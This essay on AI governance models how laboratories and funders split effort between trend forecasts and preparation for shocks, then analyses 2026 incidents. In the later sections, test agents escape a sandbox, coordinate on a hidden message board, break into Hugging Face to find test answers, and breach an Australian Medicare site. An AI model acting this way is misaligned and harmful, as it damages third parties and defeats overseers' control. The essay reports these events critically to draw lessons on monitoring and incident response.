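A sensible division makes the cheap, reversible steps automatic and has people decide on the expensive ones by a deadline. When a model from the laboratory with ten posts crosses the threshold, outside testers could get access the same day, and the laboratory could not give the model to more users until the testers report. The board would then have two weeks to approve the security project or explain in public why it won't, and the project would start automatically if the board did neither.

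## Ways to choose the split

Most work has diminishing returns. The first evaluator runs the most important tests, and the tenth runs whatever the other nine left out. If value instead rose in proportion to headcount, a manager who trusted one set of probabilities should fill all ten posts with the same kind of employee. A small model with diminishing returns and illustrative numbers can show how much the choice of decision rule matters.

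Suppose a laboratory gives a share *x* of its effort to a trend-based plan and the rest to event-robust preparation. If the trend holds, which has probability *p*, the plan yields √*x*. If a shock comes, which has probability *q*, the preparation yields √(1 − *x*). Both can happen in the same year, and so can neither, so *p* and *q* don't have to add up to 1. The expected value is

*p*√*x* + *q*√(1 − *x*)

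At the best split, the last bit of effort is worth the same in both places, so moving it would gain nothing:

*p* / (2√*x*) = *q* / (2√(1 − *x*))

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

*x* = *p*² / (*p*² + *q*²)

and the value of that split is √(*p*² + *q*²).

| | *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4 | *p* = *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best share for the trend-based plan | 80% | 50% |
| Value of the best split | 0.894 | 0.849 |
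| Loss from an even split | 5% | None |
| Loss from putting everything on the trend | 11% | 29% |
| Loss from putting everything on events | 55% | 29% |

Moderate errors in the split do little harm because the curve is nearly flat around its highest point. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of a shock at 40% and gives 80% of its effort to the trend, but the true chance is 60%. The best share for the trend would have been 64%, but the laboratory still gets more than 98% of the best achievable result. A laboratory that has made no preparation for events should therefore worry more about starting than about whether the ideal share for the trend is 65% or 80%.

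### Choosing without probabilities

Some managers may not accept any value for *p* or *q*. They can instead compare splits by *regret*, which is how much less a split yields in a particular future than the best split for that future would have yielded. Under *minimax regret*, they choose the split whose greatest regret is smallest.

| Share for the trend | Regret if only the trend holds | Regret if only a shock comes | Regret if both happen |
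|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.41 |

The even split has the smallest maximum regret, 0.29, and moving away from it in either direction increases the regret in one of the futures. If neither event happens, every split yields nothing, so the regret is zero. Because of that future, every split has a worst case of zero, and the simpler rule of choosing the option with the best worst case can't rank them.

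Minimax regret protects managers who know nothing about the odds, but it doesn't use the odds even when managers can estimate them. If *p* is 0.8 and the chance of a shock is only 1%, the rule still gives 50%, and the laboratory loses 28% of the value it could have had.

### Larger losses and lumpier work

The model so far gives preparation for a shock the same value as a successful trend-based plan. If the preparation is worth *k* times as much, the best share of effort for the trend becomes *p*² / (*p*² + *k*²*q*²). The table uses *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4.

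| Value of preparation if a shock comes (*k*) | Best share for the trend | Share under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
| 5 | 14% | 21% |
| 10 | 4% | 13% |

An error in *k* can therefore lose much more value than a modest error in *q*. A laboratory that keeps 80% of its effort on the trend when *k* is 5 loses a quarter of the attainable value. Minimax regret has the same problem, because managers need *k* to calculate the regrets.

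The best split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If output rises with the 0.3 power of effort, as Cook and Corlouer assume for research spending, the best share for the trend in the 0.8 and 0.4 case is 73%. With a power of 0.8, it is 97%. If returns do not diminish at all, the laboratory should put everything on the trend, and an even split loses 25% instead of 5%.

Some teams are useless below a certain size. Round-the-clock cover takes about five employees, so the formula's split of eight evaluators and two people on call would leave most nights uncovered. If an on-call team of fewer than five is worth nothing, that split yields 0.72, compared with 0.80 for ten evaluators and 0.85 for five of each. The laboratory should choose five of each or pay for a share of a joint team.

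### What a yes-or-no forecast leaves out

A forecaster can estimate *q*, but the laboratory also needs *k*. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risk, has long argued that the probability of an event is a poor guide to the damage it may do. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the superforecasters, thinks better probabilities are still useful. Their dispute depends on four claims.

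*The chance of a disaster doesn't tell a planner how much damage to expect.* Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall, because a fall would be much larger than a rise. The mathematics is simple. Let *P* be the probability that a loss exceeds *K*. If we count every such loss as exactly *K*, the expected loss is *KP*. The true figure also has to include the amounts above *K*. Under a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which rare extremes account for much of the total, those amounts can be most of the loss. If the chance of a loss greater than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α), the true figure is

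*KP* × α / (α − 1)

as long as α is greater than 1. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an incident costing more than $100 million. If α is 3, the expected loss from such incidents is $1.5 million. If α is 1.15, it is $7.7 million. Two laboratories could agree exactly on the 1% and still need budgets that differ by a factor of five.

If the tail exponent α is 1 or less, the average loss isn't finite. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) puts α for pandemic deaths below 1. Real losses have a ceiling, but it is so high that an estimate of the average depends almost entirely on disasters nobody has seen. AI's record of serious incidents is too short to measure its α with confidence.

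In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that their tournaments were never meant to measure the risk of rare, extreme events. To do that, they would ask forecasters for a full range of outcomes and use a scoring rule that heavily penalises missing rare events. This reply concedes the mathematical point. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues added that the probability of a disaster and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. If disasters become rarer but much larger, a forecaster may correctly lower the probability while an insurer should charge more.

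*Skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over to rare events.* Tetlock's team chose questions about outcomes that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the team's errors, measured by a standard score for probability forecasts, were 25% to 70% lower than those of several comparison groups, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But the team accepts that its methods will probably help less as events become rarer, and says nobody knows at what point they stop helping.

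Forecasts of very rare events are also hard to check. Taleb and Tetlock warned in a joint 2013 paper, quoted in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), that nobody had worked out how to run a forecasting tournament on probabilities between one in ten billion and 1%. Checking whether events given a 0.1% yearly chance happen that often would take thousands of comparable cases or thousands of years. The two sides now disagree about what the joint paper says. Tetlock and colleagues read it as saying that the two research programmes complement each other, while Taleb and colleagues read it as saying the opposite for fat-tailed risks.

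A little evidence suggests that expertise can help forecast slow or unusual events. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that experts were better than non-experts at distinguishing countries that would acquire nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't, at every forecast period. They had no clear advantage in forecasting changes to national borders. Both kinds of event are much less rare and much better understood than losing control of an AI system.

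*People can be cautious without estimating probabilities.* Taleb and colleagues give the example of a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill and gets off the plane before takeoff. For risks that can multiply and threaten a whole system, they want evidence of safety before people go ahead, rather than waiting for evidence of harm. They limit this demand to such risks, and accept that some claims of danger are frivolous.

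Tetlock and colleagues answer that somebody still has to separate the serious claims from the frivolous ones, or anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Deciding that a story is too far-fetched to act on is a probability judgement, even if nobody writes down a number. This seems right, because the passenger who doubts the pilot gets off the plane when a crash seems more likely, and would stay on if the worry were much less plausible.

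One paper compares the two programmes to two ways of improving an alarm. Better forecasters can catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. A more cautious policymaker can use the same forecasts but sound the alarm earlier. The paper's illustrative figures are roughly based on tournament results.

| Real threats caught | False alarms among harmless cases, regular forecasters | False alarms among harmless cases, superforecasters |
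|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 84% | 67% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

The bottom row supports Taleb's side more than Tetlock's. A government that insists on catching 99% of threats will also react to nearly every harmless case, and better forecasters barely reduce these false alarms. Taleb and colleagues reject the framework for insurance and similar risks, where the size of the losses is what matters.

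*Better probabilities improve decisions.* Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence reports had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic the next year from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether anybody would act differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%.

Both examples fit the allocation model. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and preparation is worth *k* = 20 times as much as a successful trend-based plan. When *q* rises from 1% to 10%, the best share of effort for the trend-based plan falls from 94% to 14%, but when *q* rises from 15% to 17%, the share only falls from 7% to 5%. Forecasts are therefore useful when they can reveal a large change in the odds, while refining a roughly correct estimate achieves very little. But this calculation assumes *k* is known, and Taleb's main objection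 is that nobody knows it for the worst risks.

A forecast can also fail to help because it omits the effect of the decision. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions. The laboratory could ask forecasters how much damage an incident would do with and without an on-call team, which comes closer to estimating *k*.

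### Testing a split against many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out *robust decision making*, a way to compare plans without first agreeing on probabilities. They argue that a radical invention or a political revolution could dominate the long-term future, and that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Asking people to agree on probabilities first may also only shift their disagreement from the policy to the probabilities, because people who already favour a policy will choose the probabilities that support it.

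Planners often prepare for an uncertain future by writing three or four scenarios. The RAND book argues that any such small set is arbitrary and gives no systematic way to compare policies. People also tend to prefer scenarios with one dramatic event, so they may neglect problems that build up slowly. With AI, planners can make the opposite mistake and neglect sudden events. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, calls for public institutions to have rules that work whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up. That is a sensible minimum, but a plan that works in all three cases could still fail if somebody steals a model.

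Robust decision making uses a computer to test plans in many more futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain the method with a climate study that Robalino and Lempert published in 2000:

1. *Build a model.* Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population of energy users whose decisions affect the economy and one another's later choices.
2. *List the options.* They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together.
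3. *Set plausible ranges.* Some inputs were well known, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide. Others had wide ranges. There were too many combinations to run, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent them.
4. *Find what matters.* They identified the five inputs that most affected the choice, varied those, and held the rest at their averages. They then calculated each policy's regret in every future.
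5. *Describe where each option does well or badly.* The combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences, and if the technology either improved with wider use or became better understood as people tried it.
6. *Look for counterexamples.* Analysts search the full range of futures for cases that upset the conclusion. They then revise the options and repeat the analysis.

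Revising the options may be the most useful step. In a flood-planning example, BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* suggests that an early round of analysis could lead planners to consider new arrangements of flood walls. For the laboratory with ten posts, the analysis might show that eight evaluators and two people on call do well unless an incident lasts more than three days. Without first settling how likely an incident is, the managers could then ask whether one that long is plausible, or arrange to borrow staff from another laboratory after the second day.

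The same approach also works with a range of probabilities. Suppose two managers agree that *p* is 0.8, but one puts the chance of a shock at 20% and the other at 80%. The first would give the trend 94% and the second would give it 50%. If the laboratory gives the trend 75%, each manager expects to lose less than 4% compared with their own preferred split. They can accept that split without agreeing on the chance of a shock, provided they agree on how much preparation would be worth in one.

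### Do the probabilities come back?

*Robust satisficing* is the decision rule most closely associated with this method. A planner sets a standard for an acceptable result and chooses the option that meets it across the widest range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether this rule actually avoids relying on probabilities.

A plan that is best on the planner's favourite estimate may be disastrous on other estimates that fit the evidence equally well, which is a good reason to want a robust plan. Some alternative rules are too cautious. One ranks plans by their expected value under the most pessimistic plausible probabilities, so a single extreme estimate can outweigh all the moderate ones. Robust satisficing gives weight to the moderate estimates too.

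But to say that one plan succeeds in more futures than another, the planner has to count or weigh the futures. Suppose the laboratory requires at least 75% of the best possible result in each of three futures: only the trend holds, only a shock comes, or both happen. Giving 80% of the effort to the trend meets this requirement in two futures, and so does giving it 20%. Now suppose an analyst splits the shock-only future into three: a theft, a cyberattack and an accident. The 20% share now meets the requirement in four futures out of five, while the 80% share still meets it in two. The analyst has in effect tripled the weight on the shock-only future, though the actual risks are the same.

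A planner who counts sets of probabilities instead of futures may still end up with a single probability. For example, giving equal weight to a 20% and a 60% chance of a shock produces an average of 40%. One possible reply, from Mogensen and Thorstad, is that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the estimates is correct. If the evidence is too vague to support any exact number, the right response is the whole range, and the weights measure how much of the range supports a plan.

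Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how convincing this reply is. Many people who use these methods describe the probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also can't work when planners count futures directly, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the objection harder to avoid in that case, and the example of the three shocks supports their view.

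Adding copies of a shock doesn't change the minimax-regret split, because the greatest regret stays the same, but the split does depend on which futures the planner includes. If the planner adds a shock in which preparation is worth 100 times as much as a successful trend-based plan, the share for the trend falls from 50% to 2%. A planner who leaves that shock out as implausible is making a rough probability judgement that greatly changes the split.

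The standard for an acceptable result matters just as much. If the laboratory requires only 60% of the best possible result, the even split meets the standard in all three original futures, and the 80% share meets it in two. At 75%, the even split meets it only if both events happen, so the 80% share ranks higher. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the method's developers define robustness as small regret but don't explain how small the regret has to be.

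One argument for judging plans by whether they are acceptable, instead of counting how often each is best, is that similar plans can take wins from each other. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax and a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins. But if there are two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax wins with 40%, although most voters like it least. Letting voters approve every policy they find acceptable avoids this. Similarly, a planner who counts how often each split is best could choose an extreme one because several similar mixed splits divided the wins between them.

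No track record can settle the matter, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of plans made this way. The objection refutes the claim that planners can do without probabilities, but it is weaker against the method itself. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was better for each combination of two disputed probabilities, so readers could check whether their own estimates changed the answer. A laboratory can do the same with *q* and *k*. This uses probabilities openly and shows which disagreements would change the decision.

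### Which mistake costs more

Many people skip these calculations and argue that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues argue in some detail that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators may improvise badly, and better-organised countries may pull ahead. By this argument, preparing too early would waste little.

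They also argue that over-preparing can do harm. Rules written too early may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and obstacles to openly released models could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Restrictions may also weaken defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, so such harms are easy to overlook next to a vivid disaster. According to Xavier, the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench poor measures while waiting may leave people exposed to harm.

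A standard result from stock control shows what the asymmetry does and doesn't justify. Suppose a government buys units of preparation without knowing how many a crisis will require. Each missing unit costs *u* and each surplus unit costs *o*. It should keep buying until the chance that it has enough reaches

*u* / (*u* + *o*)

because beyond that point the next unit is more likely to be wasted than its benefit can justify. If a missing unit costs nine times as much as a surplus one, the government should prepare for 90% of crises. If over-preparing also damages competition and makes each surplus unit three times as costly, the figure falls to 75%. So the asymmetry is a reason to prepare for more than the typical crisis, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending.

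Handling 99% of crises instead of 90% takes about twice as much preparation if α is 3, but more than seven times as much if α is 1.15, where the tail is fatter. Critics who say that a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any budget are right to worry about fat tails.

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that American leaders could have foreseen many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. This is a good reason to ask what shocks a familiar trend could produce. It is weaker evidence about how much to spend, because the examples are all crises that happened, and a fair count would also include expensive preparations for crises that never came.

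Sarma and colleagues resolve the argument by favouring measures that are useful in every scenario. Planners who choose a measure whose value depends on short timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements, should state that assumption and set a date to review the choice.

Such overlap can be valuable in the allocation model. Suppose the laboratory trains all ten people to do both jobs, and each is 80% as effective at either job as a specialist. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4, the expected value is 1.2 × √0.8 ≈ 1.07, which is 20% more than the best split between specialists. Cross-training is better as long as each person is more than about 56% as effective as a specialist at either job. The advantage shrinks if both jobs need the same people at the same time, as they might if an incident began during pre-release testing.

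### The case for resilience

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They want policy to concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Policymakers can build resilience without predicting when powerful AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

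This argument is strong if people can recover from most of the harm and have time to adapt. The strongest reply is that some harms may leave no chance to recover. Taleb and colleagues make this point about existential risks in general, and argue that people have to stop them early, while doing so still takes few resources. Rapid change could also leave people too little time to adapt, even without a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI rapidly automates a wide range of office work, comparable new jobs may not appear soon enough for retraining to help.

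Suppose a country faces a 10% yearly chance of an AI incident costing $1 billion and a 0.1% yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected yearly losses are $100 million and $10 billion. A resilience programme that halves the damage from the ordinary incident would save an average of $50 million a year, while a prevention programme that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.099% would save $100 million.

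If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% instead, prevention saves only $10 million, and the money is better spent on resilience. Forecasting tournaments can't establish which figure is right, so better forecasting probably won't end this disagreement. The disagreement matters less for some measures, such as protecting model files from theft. This reduces the risk of catastrophe without limiting who may build models, so both sides have a reason to fund it.

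## How funders, laboratories and governments divide their effort

Published budgets rarely separate plans based on trends from preparations for unforecastable events, so we have to judge how an organisation divides its effort by what it pays for and how quickly it acts when something goes wrong. In 2026, incidents involving AI *agents* (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) tested OpenAI, Anthropic and the Australian government. Funders faced a similar test in November 2022, when one of their largest donors went bankrupt.

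### Coefficient Giving's forecasts and hedges

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives far more to AI safety than any other foundation. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (such as training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

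The foundation gives two main reasons for spending now. First, many experts think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they once thought, and the head of the programme agrees, citing rapid progress in capabilities and AI companies' revenue growth. Second, the foundation expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. It argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

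Both reasons are forecasts, but being wrong about them would have different effects. If transformative AI arrives late, most of the research and training will still be useful. If the new donors don't appear, organisations that grew to use their money will have salaries that nobody else has promised to pay. Epoch AI, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year grant of $68 million. Coefficient Giving admits it doesn't know how much new money will come or when, so the forecast about donors is probably the riskier one to rely on.

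The foundation hedges by organising most of its AI teams around subjects instead of dates. A separate team, which Claire Zabel launched in 2025, works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The foundation doesn't say how much money each team controls, so outsiders can't tell whether Zabel's team controls 5% of the total or half.

Faster decisions help whatever happens. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. But the foundation says staff time limits it more than money does. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, so an unfilled post can leave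 that much unspent.

The foundation's own plans show how useful this flexibility can be. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because the foundation would put longer-term growth first if it had to choose. Within months, that giving was on course to nearly triple. Alexander Berger, the foundation's CEO, also writes in the letter that for several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, and each year it didn't. He now treats continued fast progress as the default, although he notes that extrapolating like this can also drive bubbles.

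Even individual grants are hard to classify. The foundation describes four that come to more than $308 million:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation
- over $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical research laboratory
- $68 million for Epoch AI
- the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute

Only Epoch mainly measures trends. Redwood's grant pays for a research programme, but when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate. It is hard to say how much of the $70 million pays for research and how much pays for having people like him available.

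### When a funder disappears

Other funders are growing quickly too. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, may direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from around $60 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million, and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic plans to give $100 million. Five smaller funders may add about $80 million between them. These estimates suggest a total near $1.8 billion, though they are rough and may count some grants twice. Coefficient Giving would provide about 56% of that total, mostly from the fortune of one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

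The field has depended this heavily on one fortune before. Sam Bankman-Fried held just over half of the effective altruism money that Cook and Corlouer counted in 2022. When his exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some grantees had hired people in expectation of money that never arrived. Others had received their grants but thought they might have to return them to the exchange's creditors.

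No one could have predicted this from trends in compute or capabilities. AI was doing very well at the time, and OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. A safety organisation that had perfectly forecast the demand for its work could still have been unable to pay its staff in January.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from affected grantees who worked in its areas. It considered both people who had never received their grant money and people who had received it but wanted to set it aside to return. But it paused most new commitments in those areas while it worked out how far the remaining money would go. Grantees therefore depended on one surviving funder that had uncommitted money and happened to share their priorities.

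A similar rescue would be harder today if Coefficient Giving disappeared. The other funders expect to give about $780 million in 2026. If they increased that by half, the field would have $1.17 billion, still about a third less than expected.

Grantees can partly protect themselves against losing a funder by holding a reserve. If an organisation gets a share *s* of its income from one funder and has *m* months of spending in reserve, the reserve can replace that funder's money for *m*/*s* months. An organisation with 56% of its income from one source and a six-month reserve has almost 11 months to find a replacement. The reserve helps whether the funder goes bankrupt, changes its priorities or falls out with the grantee.

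Having more funders gives less protection if their money comes from the same place. Many of the expected donors hold shares in AI companies, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. A crash in AI shares could shrink the wealth of several of them at once. Funders could prepare by agreeing beforehand who would support which grantees, and by sharing the records another foundation would need to approve a grant quickly.

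### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests how good its models are at hacking before it decides which safeguards they need. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol.

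The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
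| 5 July | After an outage, responders find a serious compromise and take the affected service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
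| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal model |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose models were responsible. According to The Record, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a customer worried about its own data.

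Planners can learn the most from 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI had people on call, its monitoring worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to a test that somebody could have stopped, but they decided not to stop it. A week later, the leaders handling the outage didn't know what the internal team had seen in May. So for most of this period OpenAI had rapid-response staff but lacked a rule for when they should stop a test and a way to connect reports from different teams.

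OpenAI has since written such a rule. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The June alert was genuine, so the rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had rated the alert among the most severe. That rating would depend on a severity scale that OpenAI was still developing in August. The company is also building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

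OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads models' chains of thought, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so it was partly testing them on a problem it had already solved, and the next incident could look different. An early alert would also have helped only if responders had acted on it, which they didn't do in June.

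The evaluators' work caused the incident that the on-call staff had to handle. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. It later found that giving a model the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Removing or flagging such tasks beforehand would have been an easy precaution.

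This complicates the choice between evaluators and an on-call team, because the simple allocation model assumed that the chance of a shock doesn't depend on how the laboratory divides its effort. Suppose instead that each of ten evaluators adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an incident costing $20 million. Each evaluator then adds $200,000 to expected yearly losses, on top of a $300,000 salary. Monitoring that prevents half of these incidents is worth $1 million a year to the laboratory, and more if it hires more evaluators.

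### How independent was the investigation?

Most of this history comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge its response. However, it let outsiders, two METR employees and Greenblatt, work at its offices for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July.

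Investigators can read what agents wrote to one another in six days, but they probably need longer to establish why the models behaved this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests starting with a narrower investigation so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

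A laboratory could agree to terms of access for outside investigators before an incident. Negotiating access afterwards delays the investigation and lets the company decide how much outsiders see when it has the most to hide. Agreed terms would help in almost any kind of AI incident, and they require little beyond some legal work and a list of people willing to take part.

### Planned and improvised pauses

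After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company says the work caused significant costs and delays but gives no figures.

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but in August it was still adding a procedure for models that misbehave, including which teams must respond, who can pause work and who can approve a restart. A contingency plan is supposed to settle those decisions in advance. OpenAI seems to have had a general plan for organising its response but to have improvised the pause.

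Improvising let OpenAI fit its new requirements to what had gone wrong, whereas a rule written in June would probably not have mentioned agents that leave one another messages. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, which gave staff a definite condition for restarting work. The disadvantage is that the people who chose the condition were also losing time and money to the pause.

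OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. This condition is weaker than the monitoring requirement because outsiders can't check whether a company is confident.

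The September response looks faster. In July, eight days passed between the start of the break-in and the alert that exposed it, whereas OpenAI announced its broader pause within five days of the September incident. The new rules may have helped, but so may the widespread publicity by then.

Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In February it had weakened its formal promise to pause, so this looks more like a decision made at the time than the result of an existing rule.

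These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work without a law or a formal trigger. They are weaker evidence that companies would do so before an incident. By August OpenAI had already suffered a very public failure, and continuing as before could have driven away customers and led to regulation. Several companies were also in trouble at the same time, and each may have had less to lose by pausing while its rivals were distracted.

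### Eighty-four days to reach Canberra

The Australian case was much less harmful but took far longer to come to light. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the defence minister's statement that the site held only aggregated data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

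The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent gained access on 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. The delay was 83 days by Australian dates, because it was already the early morning of 19 June there when the agent got in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened in between from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released.

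| Delay | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI recorded the incident | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, possibly a little earlier, so the 54-day figure could be slightly too high and the 29-day figure slightly too low. The company found the incident through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs and might never have found it otherwise.

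If a law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of recording the incident, the government would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the access. A 24-hour deadline would have reduced that to 55 days. Either law would have cut the 83-day delay by about a third, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew. To shorten those, OpenAI needed better monitoring or the government needed to notice the intrusion itself. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government hadn't noticed it.

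OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed it until a daily check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The cybersecurity team started validating the report on Monday. By Tuesday, after analysts had worked overnight, the team had confirmed the vulnerability and reported the incident to the national cyber agency.

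Once the right people were involved, the response was reasonably quick. Services Australia already had a round-the-clock security centre for dealing with ordinary hackers, and could use it for this incident too, but the AI company had no direct line to it. A list of emergency contacts would have taken almost no effort to prepare and could have saved several days. Those days might have mattered a great deal if the agent had left a way for somebody to steal patient records.

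### Reporting duties and promises

OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government ordered a rapid review and in November accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the recommendations address the failures.

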